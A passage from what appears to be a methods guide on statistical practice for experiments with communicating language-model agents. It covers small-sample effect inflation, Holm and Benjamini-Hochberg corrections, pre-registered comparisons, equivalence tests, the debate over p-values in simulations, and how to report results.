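A small study usually misses a real effect, and when it does find one, it overstates the size. Suppose the channel truly raises cooperation from 30% to 50%, and many experimenters each test it with ten runs per condition. Only about 5% of them will get a significant result from Fisher's test. With so few runs, the test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if the conditions differ by at least 50 points, so every significant result will be at least 2.5 times the true difference of 20 points. The significant results that favor the channel will show an average rise of 62 points.

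With 93 runs per condition, the average significant result would be about 22 points. The exaggeration nearly disappears because most studies of that size get a significant result, including those that underestimate the effect.

An effect that was significant in only ten runs may be smaller than it appears. If researchers publish mainly significant results, the published effects from small studies will be too large on average, and anyone who uses them to plan a new study will run too few trials. Researchers can get a much better estimate from a replication if they fix its sample size in advance and report it whatever the result.

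### Testing many things at once

Message studies can easily involve many tests, because an experimenter can combine several models, games, message types and outcomes. If none of 20 independent comparisons has a real effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$.

Two corrections are common. Holm's method sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its threshold and counts only the earlier ones as significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the $k$th smallest p-value with $0.05k/m$, finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, and counts it and all smaller ones as significant. This keeps the expected share of false positives among the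 significant results to at most 5%, provided the tests are independent or related in certain ways. The table applies both methods to five invented p-values.

| p-value | Holm limit | Accepted? | Benjamini-Hochberg limit | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.010 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.020 | Yes |
| 0.020 | 0.017 | No | 0.030 | Yes |
| 0.034 | 0.025 | No | 0.040 | Yes |
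| 0.210 | 0.050 | No | 0.050 | No |

Holm's method suits a study with a few main claims, where a mistake in any one of them would be serious. For a search through many messages to find candidates for a follow-up experiment, the Benjamini-Hochberg method is a good fit.

Chandrahas applied Holm's method to the published scores of nine language models on an exam with 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant. Those gaps were between 0.8 and 1.3 points, and their uncorrected p-values are roughly 0.02 to 0.03 by a standard calculation, so each would have been significant if tested alone. The models' answers to individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the scores as unpaired. A paired test might have found more of the gaps significant.

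The cheap-talk and Werewolf studies both corrected for their number of tests, but some others did not. *Latent Cache Flow* (2026) tests four versions of a method for passing internal data between models, comparing each with the older C2C system on four exams. It marks nine of the 16 results as significant, using exact McNemar tests without correction. Two of the nine have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05, and neither would remain significant under Holm's method. The tests were also one-sided, checking only whether the new method was better than C2C. One version scored below C2C on every exam, by 2.4 to 7.8 points, but these losses could not be found significant with one-sided tests.

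Correcting for multiple tests also raises the number of pairs a study needs. With eight pairs, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0078, but Holm's first threshold for ten tests is 0.005, so none of the ten could be significant.

#### Planning the main comparison

No correction can account for unreported tests. An experimenter may try several outcomes, ways to score invalid answers and subsets of runs, then publish the combination that gave a significant result. Each choice may seem reasonable after the fact, but a different dataset would have led to different choices. The remedy is to write down one main comparison before the runs begin, including the outcome, the alternative message, the unit of analysis, the test and the rule for excluding runs. The paper can still report other analyses as exploratory.

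The plan should also state when to stop, as Lin recommends. If an experimenter tests the data after each of five equal batches of runs and stops at the first significant result, the false positive rate rises from 5% to about 14%. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids this problem. Methods for sequential trials allow repeated looks at the data but require a stricter threshold at each one.

### Showing that a message makes little difference

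With 8 of 10 against 3 of 10, a p-value of 0.070 does not show that communication had no effect. The data are compatible with a rise of more than 70 percentage points. A result may be non-significant because the effect is small or because the sample is small.

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the experimenter needs an equivalence test. Before the runs begin, the experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and afterward checks whether the whole confidence interval for the effect lies inside it. A 90% interval corresponds to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. Krishnamachari uses a 95% interval, which is stricter.

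Suppose the equivalence margin is 5 percentage points in either direction, and agents cooperate in exactly 50 of 100 runs both with and without a channel. The observed difference is zero, but the 90% interval runs from −11.6 to +11.6 points, so the result does not establish equivalence. If the true rates are both 50%, the experimenter needs about 1,700 runs per condition for an 80% chance of establishing equivalence. Branching from frozen prefixes can reduce this number. If swapping the message changes the outcome in only 5% of pairs, equally often in each direction, about 170 pairs are enough.

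The margin needs a justification, because a wide margin makes almost any message look harmless. A safety team might base it on the number of extra violations it could tolerate in a month. The audit by Cheng and colleagues used 2.8 points because that was the gain reported for LatentMAS. Sometimes only one direction matters. For example, a developer who wants to filter messages between agents may only need to show that the filter does not lower the rate of completed work by more than 2 points.

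### Do p-values mean anything in a simulation?

If agents cooperate in 50.0% of runs without a message and 50.5% with one, the difference hardly matters. But anyone with enough computing time can make it statistically significant. About 77,000 runs per condition would be enough, and a million would typically give a p-value of around one in a trillion.

White, Rassweiler and colleagues (2014), in *Ecologists should not use statistical significance tests to interpret simulation model results*, object to p-values in simulations on these grounds. One of their examples is a model of reefs in which lobsters eat sea urchins. Its creators compared three formulas for how the lobsters feed, using 8,000 runs of each. The p-value was below $10^{-15}$, yet they concluded from plots that the choice of formula made little difference to the reef. White and colleagues also argue that the test is unnecessary,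 because the model's creators wrote three different formulas and so already knew that the results would differ at least slightly. It would be more useful to decide beforehand how large a difference would matter to the reef, then measure the difference.

Hofmann, Meyer-Nieberg and Uhlig (2018), in *Inferential Statistics and Simulation Generated Samples*, reply that this criticism is misdirected. Intervals also shrink toward zero width as the number of runs grows, so replacing p-values with intervals does not solve the problem. They imagine a barber who records one day's customers, builds a simulation from that day, and runs it 1,000 times to decide whether to hire a second barber. The result is highly significant, but if the day was unusual, every run repeats the same error. Replaying one message in one scenario 1,000 times has the same weakness.

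Hofmann and colleagues also describe a case where significance tests work well with huge samples. Engineers test random-number generators with up to 100 million numbers, because smaller samples can't reveal a modern generator's tiny flaws. They treat p-values as low as 0.0001 as inconclusive and reject a generator only at around $10^{-8}$.

For language-model agents, the strength of White and colleagues' argument depends on the number of runs. Changing almost any word in a prompt slightly shifts a model's choice probabilities, so an effect of exactly zero is implausible for most messages, and a large enough experiment will always detect an effect. But many published studies have only two to twenty independent games per condition. With so few games, chance is a serious alternative explanation for a difference between conditions, and a p-value is a reasonable check on it.

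An effect of exactly zero is realistic when nothing has been altered, as in a resampled control. If two sets of unaltered replays with fresh seeds were compared, a very small p-value would indicate a fault in the replay system, as it does in tests of random-number generators.

#### When to stop adding runs

Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, reject p-values for simulations and propose a stopping rule instead. After each run, the researcher divides the variance of the outcome by its mean and multiplies by 100. The simulation stops once this number has changed by less than a chosen threshold for a chosen number of runs in a row. The rule depends on how stable the variance is, not on whether the conditions differ, so it does not favor stopping when a difference has appeared by chance.

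However, a stable variance does not guarantee a precise estimate of the effect. After 50 runs with a yes-or-no outcome and a rate near 50%, one more run can change the number by at most about 1. A threshold of 1 could therefore stop the experiment soon afterwards, when the standard error of each rate is still about 7 points. The rule also depends on units, because scoring success as 100 instead of 1 makes the number 100 times larger. An experimenter can avoid both problems by continuing until the 95% interval for the effect is narrower than a chosen width, such as 10 points.

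#### What to report

Krishnamachari advises reporting the size of the effect first and the p-value last. The size should be in natural units, such as percentage points or violations per 100 runs. Standardized measures, which divide the effect by the standard deviation, can mislead when a model answers almost the same way every time, a problem that Lin also raises. If an agent's trust ratings have a standard deviation of 0.1 on a ten-point scale, a message that raises them by only 0.1 has a standardized effect of 1, which is conventionally considered large.

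A report of the opening example might read: "The agents cooperated in 8 of 10 runs with the channel and 3 of 10 without it, a difference of 50 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 74; Fisher's exact test, p = 0.070). All runs used one scenario and one model. We chose this comparison and the number of runs in advance."
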